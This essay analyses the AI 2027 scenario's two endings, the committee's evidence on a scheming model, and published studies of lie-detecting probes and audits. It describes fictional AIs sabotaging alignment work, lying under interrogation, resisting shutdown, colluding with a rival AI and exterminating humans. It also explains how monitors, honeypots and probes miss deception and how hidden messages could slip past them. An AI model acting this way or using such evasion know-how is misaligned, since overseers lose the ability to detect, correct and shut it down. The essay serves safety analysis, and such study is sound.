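# The race and slowdown endings of AI 2027 as contingency planning

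## What is AI 2027, and where does its story divide?

*AI 2027* is a scenario, told mostly month by month, of how AI systems might come to surpass humans at every mental task. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published it online on 3 April 2025. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it automates its own research. In October 2027, a committee of company leaders and government officials hears that OpenBrain's best model may be working against its makers and votes on how to respond. The story splits into two endings at this vote (the fork). In the race ending, the company keeps using the model, and almost everyone is dead by the end of 2030. In the slowdown ending, the company shuts the model down and builds successors that people can understand, and at least some humans stay in charge.

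### Who wrote it, and how

The scenario has five authors. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher who wrote a shorter, rougher scenario in 2021. The group says the earlier scenario got many things wrong, but it predicted US export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs more than a year before ChatGPT. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was still a student at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander volunteered to rewrite their drafts in a livelier style.

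Lifland told Filan (2026), in *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that he had made a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Larsen joined around the middle of that year, and Dean, working part-time, forecast computing power and security. The team wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then asked what would happen next and carried on until they reached an ending. According to Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in the PDF edition of *AI 2027*, they then scrapped the draft and started over, many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (games in which people play out a crisis in assigned roles) and on feedback from over 100 people, dozens of them experts in AI governance or technical AI work.

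This process produced the race ending first. The authors say they were not aiming for any particular outcome, and that this course of events seemed most plausible to them. They then went back to October 2027 and wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely leave humans in control, starting from the same situation. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that this ending was harder to write because they had to reach a good outcome from an already difficult position.

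Lifland also told Filan that the authors wrote two endings to show which decisions separated success from failure, and because they worried that a single ending would make them look surer than they were. For a while they tried to write a slowdown that would end well even if two or three months were too short to make the AI safe. They struggled to make this realistic, because a longer pause required geopolitical assumptions they found very hard to believe. The published ending therefore relies on a quick technical fix that happens to work.

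### The ideas behind the story

OpenBrain, like real developers, writes down how its models should behave. Its document is called the Spec, short for model specification (OpenAI uses that name for its own, while Anthropic has a constitution). The Spec combines a few broad goals, such as assisting the user, with a long list of specific dos and don'ts. OpenBrain trains its models to follow it but cannot check whether the training worked. A neural network learns its behaviour from data, so engineers cannot look up its goals in its code. Researchers have to infer them from what the model does.

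A model is aligned, in the story's terms, if it has internalised the Spec in the right way: it pursues the goals in the document and keeps to the rules in all circumstances. A misaligned model has taken on something else. The classic case, for Kokotajlo and Lifland, is a model that follows the Spec only as long as doing so serves some other goal. The OpenBrain models get worse in this respect as they get more capable:

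- Agent-2 is mostly aligned, with a tendency to flatter.
- Agent-3 is misaligned but doesn't plot. It tries to do what looks good to OpenBrain, which is often different from what is good.
- Agent-4 is adversarially misaligned. It understands that its aims differ from the company's, and it schemes to further its own.

The authors trace this decline to the way OpenBrain scores its models. Most of the training rewards success at difficult tasks. A small part rewards honesty, but outside a fairly narrow range of questions with checkable answers, it also rewards claims that merely appear honest. Agent-4 ends up with whatever aims earned the highest scores. In the authors' summary, its goals are to keep doing AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown, and it cares about human preferences about as much as most people care about those of insects. The authors are unsure of this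 part. Lifland recalled giving the particular goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, reasoning that any specific guess about an AI's goals is unlikely to be right.

Much then depends on whether anyone can see what a model is thinking. The reasoning models of 2025 write out their steps in words before they answer, and researchers can read this chain of thought or have other models read it. But words carry little information. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words), and one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, about as much as a single number in the model's internal state, which contains thousands of such numbers. The later layers can pass results back to the earlier layers only through the tokens the model has written, so nearly all of the information in that state is lost at each step.

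In the story, OpenBrain removes the bottleneck in March 2027 by feeding the model's internal vectors straight back into its early layers. AI 2027 calls the result neuralese. It could carry more than 1,000 times as much information per step, but humans can't read it, so researchers have to ask the model to translate its thoughts or try to interpret the vectors with limited tools.

When AI 2027 was published, the authors knew of no leading company that had put this technique into its frontier models. They guessed that it slowed training too much to be worthwhile. Training on ordinary text can process many tokens at once because the whole sentence is known in advance, but with neuralese each step has to wait for the vector from the previous step. They forecast that the technique would be much more worthwhile by April 2027. They also concede that the first AIs to automate research may still think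 in mostly faithful English, in which case people would notice misalignment far more easily and the story would be more optimistic.

The last idea is the progress multiplier, which measures how much AI speeds up AI research. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without. The multiplier accounts for the time experiments take to run but excludes gains from adding computing power, which AI 2027 credits with about half of all progress. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes AI as a whole advance only about 5 times faster. A high multiplier also doesn't mean that progress can continue forever. If human researchers alone would halve the cost of training a GPT-4-class model every year, a multiplier of 100 would halve it every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before reaching the diminishing returns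 that humans alone would have reached years later.

### From Agent-3 to the committee

In the story, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, and Agent-2 raises it to 3 in January 2027. A month later, Chinese intelligence steals Agent-2's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. The theft greatly narrows OpenBrain's lead over its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

Agent-3, the first model with neuralese, follows in March. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders sped up thirtyfold. The multiplier still reaches only 4, because extra coding labour brings diminishing returns and other parts of research limit progress. It rises to 10 in June and 25 in August. By then DeepCent, with a multiplier of 10, is two months behind. China has about 10% of the world's computing power for AI, while OpenBrain alone has 20% and all American companies together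 have 70%.

Agent-4 arrives in September. A single copy is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies run at about 50 times human thinking speed. They speed up algorithmic progress about 50-fold, to roughly a year's worth every week. OpenBrain relies on Agent-4 to design its successor, Agent-5, which is supposed to follow the Spec. Agent-4 plans to make Agent-5 serve Agent-4 instead. Agent-3, which monitors Agent-4, finds circumstantial evidence of sabotage, and the alignment researchers write a memo. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent system, even if it is less capable. Company leaders are interested, but they fear that pausing alone would give China the lead.

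In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause. The White House, which had already begun to worry about the power gathering in one private company, expands its contract with OpenBrain to set up the Oversight Committee, made up of several government employees and the company's leadership.

The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that everything at OpenBrain now depends on that model and that, if it is misaligned, continuing to trust it carries a serious risk of an AI takeover. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is only two months behind. A slowdown would give up America's lead unless the government could sabotage the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiate a last-minute treaty, and neither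 looks likely. The CEO, feigning neutrality, proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while OpenBrain continues at almost full speed.

### The two endings

The vote is 6–4 in both versions, so two members changing sides would turn one story into the other. AI Futures Project then tells the race and slowdown endings as follows.

| Date | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
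|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Quick fixes make the warning signs go away and leave the problem in place. | The committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts the copies of Agent-4 off from their shared memory, brings in outside researchers, catches the model lying and shuts it down. The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English. It is still misaligned, and its multiplier is 20 where Agent-4's had reached 70. |
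| November 2027 | Agent-4 completes Agent-5, which serves Agent-4's interests. China, now three months behind, offers large concessions for a pause; the President declines. | The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industry, to move most of the computing power of five rival companies to OpenBrain. Its share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 becomes an adviser to leading members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders. This is probably the last month in which humans could have kept control. | DeepCent has caught up. American and Chinese diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international regulator, and agree on nothing. |
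| January–February 2028 | DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI, is also misaligned. It sees what Agent-5 is doing and comes to terms with it against the humans. | OpenBrain builds Safer-2, which is aligned and readable, and then Safer-3, with a multiplier of 200 against DeepCent's 150. The President chooses to race China for outright victory. |
| April–December 2028 | OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public. Both countries set up special economic zones that AIs run, and by the end of the year the zones turn out a million robots a month. | Safer-4, a superintelligence, arrives in April. In July it strikes a bargain with DeepCent-2, which is misaligned and betrays China. The two countries sign a treaty and start replacing their chips with ones that can run only treaty-abiding AIs. The Vice President wins the November election. |
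| 2029 | The two countries replace their AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the aims of both misaligned parents. | Robots and fusion power spread, and medicine cures many diseases. Most people live on a basic income or in makeshift jobs, and inequality soars. |
| 2030 | Consensus-1 kills almost all humans with biological weapons in the middle of the year, and goes on to settle space. | An AI-assisted, bloodless coup topples the Chinese government. A world government forms under obvious American control, and people begin to settle the solar system. |

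For most of 2028 and 2029, an ordinary citizen would have trouble telling which ending they were living in. Both have soaring growth, new medicines every week, generous payments to people who lose their jobs, and a peace treaty that the AIs negotiated and a new AI named Consensus-1 enforces. China's AI is misaligned in both endings, but the American AI is misaligned only in the race ending, where most people believe until the last months that it is on their side. The slowdown ending leaves open the large question of whether the Oversight Committee, which controls the superintelligence, ever gives that power back to elected institutions. AI 2027 treats both answers as plausible.

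### What the authors claim for it

The authors present all of this as a forecast. They write that *AI 2027* "is not a recommendation or exhortation" and that their goal is "predictive accuracy", and Kokotajlo and Lifland add that they hope the events they depict never happen. Lifland told Filan that they tried to write what they thought most likely on the main points, such as misalignment and government involvement, and then filled in details they knew were individually improbable. They also included some less likely events on purpose. If each month has a 3% chance of something very strange, a story that always picks the most likely event will contain nothing strange. In hindsight, Lifland thinks theirs had too few strange events.

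AI Futures Project thinks the committee's choice to slow down is better than the choice to race, but it does "not endorse many of the choices made in either branch". At the close of the slowdown ending, the organization says that this ending makes optimistic technical assumptions and shows how humanity might muddle through if it is lucky and decent people win the struggles for power. The organization would not choose the ending as a plan to aim for, but adds that many others, most notably Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to be aiming for something like it. Its own recommendations came later, mainly in *AI 2040: Plan A* of July 2026, which, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, calls for delaying superintelligence to 2040.

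The 2027 in the title was the authors' modal year, the single year they thought most likely for the arrival of AI at the human level across the board. Their medians, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. At publication, Lifland's median was 2030 for the superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best company engineer does, but faster and more cheaply. In November 2025 the group added a note to the scenario's front page to clear up confusion about the title year.

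Their later forecasts use a slightly easier milestone, the automated coder, which is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to a news summary, AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

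In August 2026, in its most recent update, AI Futures Project shortened the forecasts slightly again. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasting for that round, gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. Kokotajlo also tried a cruder check, comparing the pace of events so far with the pace in the story. At 75% of the story's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. All of these dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows it.

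In the story, the superhuman coder appears in March 2027, seven months before the committee meets. If that interval held, Kokotajlo's April median forecast would put the vote at about the start of 2029, and Lifland's would put it at about the start of 2031.

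## Did the committee have enough evidence to stop?

The researchers who brief the Oversight Committee can't prove that Agent-4 is working against OpenBrain. They have one strange test result, many alarms, and some worrying experiments on other models. Whether that is enough depends on how likely Agent-4 is to be misaligned, given this evidence, and on how likely misalignment has to be before stopping becomes the better bet. The committee hardly discusses that threshold.

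### The evidence and the replies

The strange result comes from adding noise (random disturbances) to copies of Agent-4. Noise should make a neural network perform worse or leave it unchanged. But Agent-3, which is in charge of testing Agent-4, finds that the noisy copies do better on some alignment tasks, though not on most other tasks. One explanation is that Agent-4 has been devoting part of its ability to sabotaging alignment work, and the noise disrupts this.

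The alarms come from probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate whether the model is, for example, lying. OpenBrain trained its probes on many examples of bad behaviour, such as plotting against humans or putting backdoors into code, and runs them while the model works. The probes suggest that copies of Agent-4 think about deception and AI takeover quite a lot. One innocent explanation is that Agent-4 does alignment research and can't study deception without thinking about it. But Kokotajlo and Lifland add in a note that the alarms sometimes go off while Agent-4 is doing other things.

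The experiments use model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately misalign to see whether their methods would catch and correct the misalignment. At OpenBrain, the test models stay misaligned through training, and the researchers wouldn't have known if they hadn't built them that way. The tests Agent-4 passes are therefore weak evidence that it is aligned. The experiments don't make it more likely that Agent-4 is misaligned, because they would have come out the same if it were aligned.

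The other side has three replies. First, probes and red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour) are both prone to false alarms, so as far as OpenBrain knows, all of these alarms could be false. OpenBrain has had this problem before. Kokotajlo and Lifland mention that AI companies in the story ignored their lie detectors because the detectors so often flagged honest models. Second, a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm anyway, because Agent-3 monitors it inside secure datacentres. Third, DeepCent is only two months behind. The CEO's compromise will appeal to anyone who finds these replies about half convincing.

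The reply about monitoring is weaker than it sounds, though false alarms are a more serious objection. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate that if OpenBrain uses 1% of its computing power for monitoring, and the monitor uses a tenth as much computing power as Agent-4, it can check about one in ten of Agent-4's computational steps. Agent-3 reviews every line of code Agent-4 writes, but it is much less intelligent than Agent-4. Agent-4 also runs the company's cybersecurity, so OpenBrain partly relies on Agent-4 for protection against it.

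### What an alarm is worth

Suppose that before any testing the committee puts the chance that Agent-4 is misaligned at 20%, and that an alarm goes off for 90% of misaligned models and 40% of sound ones. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from *AI 2027*. Out of 100 such models, 20 are misaligned, and 18 of those set off the alarm. Of the 80 sound models, 32 also set it off. So 18 of the 50 models that set off the alarm are misaligned, and one alarm raises the probability from 20% to 36%.

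For several alarms it is easier to work with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Each alarm multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, the number of times more often it goes off in misaligned models than in sound ones. After three alarms:

0.25 × 2.25 × 2.25 × 2.25 ≈ 2.85, which is a probability of 74%.

The multiplication works only if the alarms are independent, both among sound models and among misaligned ones. Among sound models, for example, a false alarm from one test must not make a false alarm from another more likely. If all three tests instead respond to the same thing, such as the amount of thinking about deception that alignment research requires, the alarms will go off together or not at all. The second and third alarms then add no evidence to the first, and the probability stays at 36%.

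Whether the two tests are independent matters more than most improvements to the alarm. An alarm that caught every misaligned model, instead of 90% of them, would raise the probability of misalignment only to 38%. To reach 74% with a single alarm, OpenBrain would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 40% to about 8%. The committee can spend an afternoon considering what innocent cause might have set off both tests, whereas it can't get a much better probe within a week.

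Agent-4 has effectively set off two alarms, since the model organisms would have given the same result either way. Two independent alarms would put the committee's estimate at 56%. The noise test and the probes look fairly independent, because one measures how well Agent-4 works and the other reads its internal activity, and it is hard to think of a harmless quirk that would affect both. But a fault in Agent-3's testing could explain both results, and AI Futures Project describes Agent-3 as not thinking very carefully about whether it gives the humans an accurate picture. With these numbers, the committee's estimate should fall between 36% and 56%. It would have been worth asking people to repeat the noise test without Agent-3's help.

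### How reliable are real detectors?

Work published in 2026 provides real rates to compare with the invented 90% and 40%. Probes can do much better than those figures in the laboratory, but some of their failures are the kind that would matter a great deal to the committee.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, roughly half of which contained a statement the model had reason to know was false. They then gave AI agents ordinary tasks in simulated computer environments, and in some runs they also told the agent to do a second, hidden task. After each step, the researchers added a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for. They filled in "yes" and "no" as answers and compared the probe's scores for the two.

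The researchers' main measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen bad step a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one. Guessing would give 50%. The best probes reached 98.7% in one set of environments and 98.0% in the other, slightly ahead of the best monitors that read a record of the agent's actions (97.7% and 97.6%). The probes didn't need the agent's written reasoning. That would be a great advantage with Agent-4, whose reasoning no human can read.

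Unlike Agent-4, these agents misbehaved because someone had told them to. Another test used falsehoods that nobody had planted for the experiment. Models developed in China often give false answers to politically sensitive questions, and the probes separated those answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 98% on all but the smallest model. This version of the task was fairly easy because the researchers kept only answers that a judge model had rated as clearly deceptive or clearly truthful.

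The closest test to the committee's problem used eight models that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The test was whether a probe could distinguish a model's false denials of its own goal from true denials of goals it didn't have. The probe's AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the models, and 81% and 83% on two more. It was only 63% on the last, a model trained to underperform in mathematics, and Hollinsworth and colleagues give evidence that this model may not have believed it had the goal. They also report that an earlier team, led by Alan Cooney, had found probes ineffective in this setting, so results seem to depend a good deal on how one builds the probe.

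The probe's reliability varied widely within one of the eight models, which the researchers had trained to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to behave normally with users of the free version. The probe caught 94% of false denials when the model's instructions described the user as a business customer, but only 2% when they described a free customer. It wrongly flagged 2% of honest denials in both cases.

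An alarm in the business setting would raise the probability from 20% to 92%. In the free setting, it would leave the probability at 20%, because the alarm went off no more often for false denials than for honest ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different role with free users, in which it may "believe" that it has no hidden goal. They conclude that probing a model before release can miss a danger that belongs to a role the model isn't playing at the time.

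Tests that a model recognises as tests have a similar weakness. OpenBrain uses honeypots, staged situations in which a model seems to have a chance to misbehave unseen. According to AI Futures Project, the honeypots are shorter and simpler than Agent-4's daily work, so Agent-4 recognises them and behaves well. AI 2027 doesn't report how often this happens. But if a misaligned model passes a test as often as an aligned one, a pass doesn't change the odds that the model is misaligned, however many times the company repeats the test.

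False alarms are harder to judge, because a probe with a high AUROC can still miss many deceptive runs when it is set to give few false alarms. In one test from *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents under pressure, researchers replayed recorded runs of a Gemini model through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied probes to the second model's activity. The probe for outright falsification had an AUROC of 97.9%. But when the researchers set it to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught only 56.8% of the runs with falsification, and at 1% it caught 18.9%.

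Even a false-alarm rate of 2% per turn can be high. If false alarms occurred at random, about a third of innocent 20-turn runs would set off the probe at least once. If OpenBrain checked each of its 300,000 copies of Agent-4 once, with a 2% false-alarm rate, it would get 6,000 alarms from a sound model.

The number of alarms is weak evidence without knowing how many a sound model would produce. The laboratory researchers know that number because they have honest cases to compare with the dishonest ones. OpenBrain can't make that comparison because it has no Agent-4 that it knows to be sound. This is the best version of the false-alarm objection, but it applies much less to the noise test, where the company can compare Agent-4's results on different tasks.

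A company could also order a full audit, in which an investigator questions the model, examines it with various tools and tries to identify what is wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this works, using 56 models trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user or opposition to AI regulation, and not to confess it. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

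The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which had another model write many different openings for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The same tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on one group of models, but its advantage largely disappeared on the hardest ones. Tools for looking inside the model helped with some models, but the investigator did best without them.

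The investigator knew that every model had something hidden in it, so these figures don't show how often it would wrongly flag a model with nothing hidden. They do show that a thorough examination can easily miss something hidden. Agent-3 also has the harder job of auditing a model much smarter than itself.

The studies suggest that the committee should give an alarm more weight than the absence of one. An alarm from a good probe is strong evidence if researchers have measured how often the probe gives false alarms in that setting. A quiet probe, a clean audit or a passed honeypot may be very weak evidence.

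### How sure did the committee have to be?

Suppose the committee assigns probability p to Agent-4 being misaligned. Let D be the loss from an AI takeover and C the loss if the rival, DeepCent, wins the race. Stopping raises DeepCent's chance of winning by q. For simplicity, assume that a misaligned Agent-4 takes over if the committee lets it continue, and that stopping prevents this.

Continuing then has an expected loss of p × D, and stopping has an expected loss of q × C. (The chance that the rival wins anyway is the same on both sides and drops out.) Stopping is better when pD is greater than qC, or

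p > qC/D.

If stopping adds 30 percentage points to the rival's chances, and a rival victory is half as bad as a takeover, the threshold is 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%. That is below the 20% the committee started with in the example, so with these numbers it should have stopped before the first alarm.

Some numbers favour continuing. If p is 36% and a rival victory is half as bad as a takeover, continuing is better only if stopping adds more than 72 points to the rival's chances. If p is 56%, no increase would be large enough. The opponents' stronger argument is that a rival victory would be about as bad as a takeover, because then an increase of 36 or 56 points would be enough. They have some grounds for this, as DeepCent's AI turns out to be misaligned in both endings. But this argument depends on how dangerous a Chinese victory would be, not on the evidence being inconclusive. Inconclusive evidence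 doesn't show that the company should continue, because a probability well short of proof can still be far above the threshold.

The same calculation applies to the CEO's compromise. Even if it didn't shorten the lead at all, with p at 36% and the threshold at 15%, the extra training and monitoring would have to prevent a takeover in more than 58% of the cases in which Agent-4 is misaligned. The model organisms matter here because the compromise relies on OpenBrain's training and tests. They show that the training doesn't reliably remove this kind of misalignment and that the tests wouldn't reveal the failure.

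The formula leaves out several things, including the chance that stopping fails. The replacement may be misaligned too, for instance, as Safer-1 is in the slowdown ending. If stopping prevents a takeover only half the time, the threshold doubles to 30%. That weakens the case for stopping, though 36% would still be above the threshold.

The formula also assumes that stopping is final, while the safety team asks only to shelve Agent-4 until the team can finish more tests. DeepCent is two months behind, so OpenBrain could pause for two or three weeks and still be ahead. If a short pause added 5 percentage points to DeepCent's chances, the threshold for pausing would be 2.5%, and the committee would know more afterwards. The slowdown ending begins roughly this way. The researchers isolate older copies of Agent-4, ask each the same questions about its past work and get contradictory answers. Within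 the month, they have enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

A real committee couldn't count on such a quick result. Short pauses can also grow into long ones, and in the story DeepCent has caught up by December. Even so, a pause with an end date would set America back much less than the choice the opponents describe, in which the country gives up its lead.

A member who prefers to wait for proof is in effect voting to continue, and accepts the expected loss of p × D in the meantime. Waiting might make sense if the evidence were likely to improve while Agent-4 carried on. In the race ending it gets worse, because OpenBrain's quick fixes make the warning signs disappear and leadership concludes that the fixes worked. If such fixes remove the warning signs in sound and misaligned models alike, their absence is not evidence either way. Meanwhile, Agent-4 is building its successor. Kokotajlo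 and Lifland think it "very plausible" that scheming like Agent-4's would never be discovered, so a committee that insists on proof might wait until it no longer has a choice.

### Same evidence, opposite votes

The same ten people hear the same evidence before voting 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so something other than the evidence must change two members' votes. AI Futures Project gives no reason for the vote to continue. It gives two reasons for the vote to slow down: the members' own fears of misalignment and "immense public pressure". That pressure comes from the leaked memo and the backlash that follows, which is also part of the reason the committee exists. A whistleblower and a newspaper may have done as much to stop Agent-4 as the noise test did.

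Even then, the faction that wants to go faster is still strong, and OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running until the contradictory answers come in. Kokotajlo and Lifland say this was enough evidence for the company's leadership and would have been far more than enough for most people.

The members could read the evidence the same way and still vote differently. Suppose they all agree that the probability is 50%. A member who accepts the figures in the example has a threshold of 15% and votes to stop. Another member, who thinks that stopping would add 90 percentage points to DeepCent's chances and that a Chinese victory would be as bad as an AI takeover, has a threshold of 90% and votes to continue. A single alarm from any probe in the published studies would not raise a starting suspicion of 20% much above that second threshold.

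## Could the company shut down the suspect AI and return to models humans can read?

The vote to slow down leaves Agent-4 running. OpenBrain first removes the memory that Agent-4's copies share, then looks for proof, then shuts the model down and builds the Safer series to replace it. Each stage depends on something the committee couldn't have counted on when it voted. The early assumptions are fairly reasonable. The weakest come late, when OpenBrain has an aligned model that people can read and uses it to build a model that people can't read.

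### Getting the truth out of Agent-4

Until October, the copies of Agent-4 share what they know through a memory bank of vectors, which no human can read. The AI Futures Project likens this to telepathy. Once OpenBrain locks the bank, half a million copies have to send each other English messages on Slack, and weaker models are fast enough to read all of them. The copies also have to stay consistent with lies that Agent-4 told earlier, and many have to invent new ones to do so. The alignment team looks for these lies and uses them to train a better lie detector.

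This assumes that Agent-4 is much less dangerous when its copies can't coordinate. Within the story, there is good reason to think so. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that a single copy doesn't mind being shut down, because that happens all the time in ordinary research. Only the collective tries to preserve itself, and the lock weakens the collective. But each copy still thinks in neuralese, and English messages can carry a code. In another context, AI Futures Project raises the possibility of AIs communicating through text that looks harmless to monitors. The lock probably makes plotting slower and riskier without ruling it out.

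OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. Only about ten people in the secret part of the company had at least a year's experience of the problem, so the newcomers multiply its expertise by five. Vetting them quickly seems feasible, since the company had rushed most of its staff through security clearances a few months before. Those clearances had also pushed out people sympathetic to AI safety, for fear that they would leak. That the newcomers could be useful within weeks seems less plausible, because they have to retrace research by a model that does a year's work every week, in a field with no settled methods. Kokotajlo and Lifland remark that at least one expert will call almost anything safe, especially if it was the expert's own idea. Adding researchers makes groupthink less likely, but they would still have no agreed way to settle their disagreements.

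The breakthrough comes when the researchers use an old police method and question copies of Agent-4 separately. They take frozen versions from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, and ask each the same questions about its work on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a neural network compute. Even without communicating, the copies all tell the same simple lie, that the techniques are too complicated for humans to understand. But the researchers are experts in this subject, and when they keep asking about details, the copies contradict each other.

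The copies are nearly the same network, so they will often make up the same answer, but a long interrogation can still catch them lying. As a rough calculation, suppose three of them agree on an invented detail 90% of the time. They would then get through five questions without a contradiction 59% of the time (0.9⁵), but through fifty questions only 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰).

Honest copies would sometimes contradict each other too, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. The researchers would therefore also need to ask the copies about routine work, which nobody has a reason to hide, and see whether they contradict each other less. The method also depends on the copies giving detailed answers, because a copy that claimed to have tried an idea and got nowhere would give the team little to check. The humans were lucky that Agent-4 lied so poorly, since it had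 every reason to expect this method. OpenBrain had used a similar one on Agent-3 in April, wiping its memory and asking it the same thing under a different pretence.

The team uses the new lie detector to recheck Agent-4's earlier statements and learns what it was hiding. Agent-4 had figured out most of how to interpret a neural network's internal workings, and was saving the results to align the next model to itself. Human experts could follow much of what it found. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and restarts older models, including Agent-3.

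Going back to Agent-3 is safer but still risky, because Agent-3 is also misaligned. It doesn't plot, but it tends to produce whatever looks good. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that it is worse at alignment research than at making AI more capable, because it has had hardly any training in alignment research. They also say that OpenBrain got into this situation partly by trusting Agent-3's research too much. The humans now have to use the same assistant while trusting it less, and they have to do so under time pressure.

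### Would Agent-4 let this happen?

Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research, runs the company's cybersecurity, and wants to avoid being shut down. Yet in the slowdown ending it mostly keeps to its tasks while OpenBrain locks its memory and collects evidence against it. When a reader raised this objection, Kokotajlo called it the best the team had received so far. He had thought of it himself and decided not to change the story.

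He replied that Agent-4 might be excellent at AI research but not good enough at company politics to get the outcome it wants. If it is good enough at politics, he said, the result is the race ending, so the objection may only show that the slowdown ending is less likely. He also said the committee could decide on the memory lock out of Agent-4's sight and carry it out before Agent-4 could react. Kokotajlo added that trying to escape earlier, while the humans were still arguing, would have been very risky for Agent-4.

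The reader answered that doing nothing was risky too, if the slowdown ending had any real chance of happening. A little algebra helps here. Let s be the chance that the humans shut Agent-4 down if it stays quiet, and r the chance that resistance would succeed. If Agent-4 gets what it wants whenever it avoids a shutdown, it does better to resist when

r > 1 − s.

Before the vote, a shutdown is about as likely as not, so resistance would have to succeed more than half the time to be worth trying. If a shutdown is 95% likely, resistance is worth trying with anything above a 5% chance of success. Agent-4's patience therefore makes sense in September but much less sense at the end of October. By investigating first, OpenBrain leaves Agent-4 some hope of being cleared, which gives it a reason to behave, but also leaves Agent-4 running for longer.

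As the reader also pointed out, Kokotajlo's third reply has a practical problem. Someone has to plan, write and test the lock, and it is hard to see how they could hide that work from the AI in charge of security. The obvious solution is to prepare earlier. In August 2027, before Agent-4 exists, government and OpenBrain officials agree to have an emergency shutdown system for datacentres where anyone detects something suspicious. If they had built and tested it that month, and kept it away from whichever model handled security, they would have avoided much of this problem. *AI 2027* never mentions the system again.

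Kokotajlo said nothing of this kind had happened in the team's wargames, but acknowledged that the players may have lacked imagination. This isn't very reassuring, since human players can't easily play the part of something smarter than they are.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (January 2026) makes two main changes to AI 2027. Agent-4 resists being shut down, and OpenBrain has two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it. The scenario also makes alignment slightly easier, the US government somewhat more competent, and AI persuasion more important.

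In this version, the government has Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, test each other for a week. Human scientists find the results ambiguous, but the President decides that an AI more likely than not to be misaligned can't keep running, and he orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. It survives elsewhere, and by December, Agent-4 and its Chinese counterpart are strong enough to bargain with Elara-3, which is aligned. The three AIs agree to divide the universe. Humans keep the Earth and a quarter of the resources of space, Agent-4 gets another quarter, and the Chinese AI gets half. At the start of 2028, governments turn off about 90% of the world's computing power for AI to enforce the treaty that accompanies the deal.

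That is far better for humans than the race ending. They get a deal largely because they have an aligned AI about as capable as the AIs they face. OpenBrain in *AI 2027* has no such AI when it moves against Agent-4, so resistance in the original story could easily have ended worse.

In the scenario, experts also conclude that an adversarially misaligned model could probably protect its goals from further training, so developers would have to start again with a new model and different methods. This matches what OpenBrain's experiments on deliberately misaligned models suggested, and it is the best reason for replacing Agent-4 instead of trying to repair it. The scenario is fiction, so none of this proves anything about real models.

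### Thinking in English again

The enlarged team argues about dozens of research programmes and puts the most resources into faithful chain of thought. This approach aims to make each model reason in English, as the models of 2025 did, and avoids training the thoughts to look nice. The resulting model, Safer-1, starts from the pretraining of Agent-2 (the first and broadest stage of its training, before OpenBrain had neuralese) and lacks the vector-based reasoning and memory of later models.

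The team also uses paraphrasers to reword the model's thoughts, which keeps the plain meaning but destroys most signals hidden in the choice of words. For large tasks, the team has separate copies of Safer-1 make the plan, explain it and carry it out, so no single copy controls the whole job.

Safer-1 is still misaligned because OpenBrain trains it in largely the same way as Agent-4, and that training rewards the same deception and pursuit of power. But the humans can generally follow its thinking and would soon notice any substantial plotting. They can also see in some detail how its goals differ from the Spec, which they never could with Agent-4.

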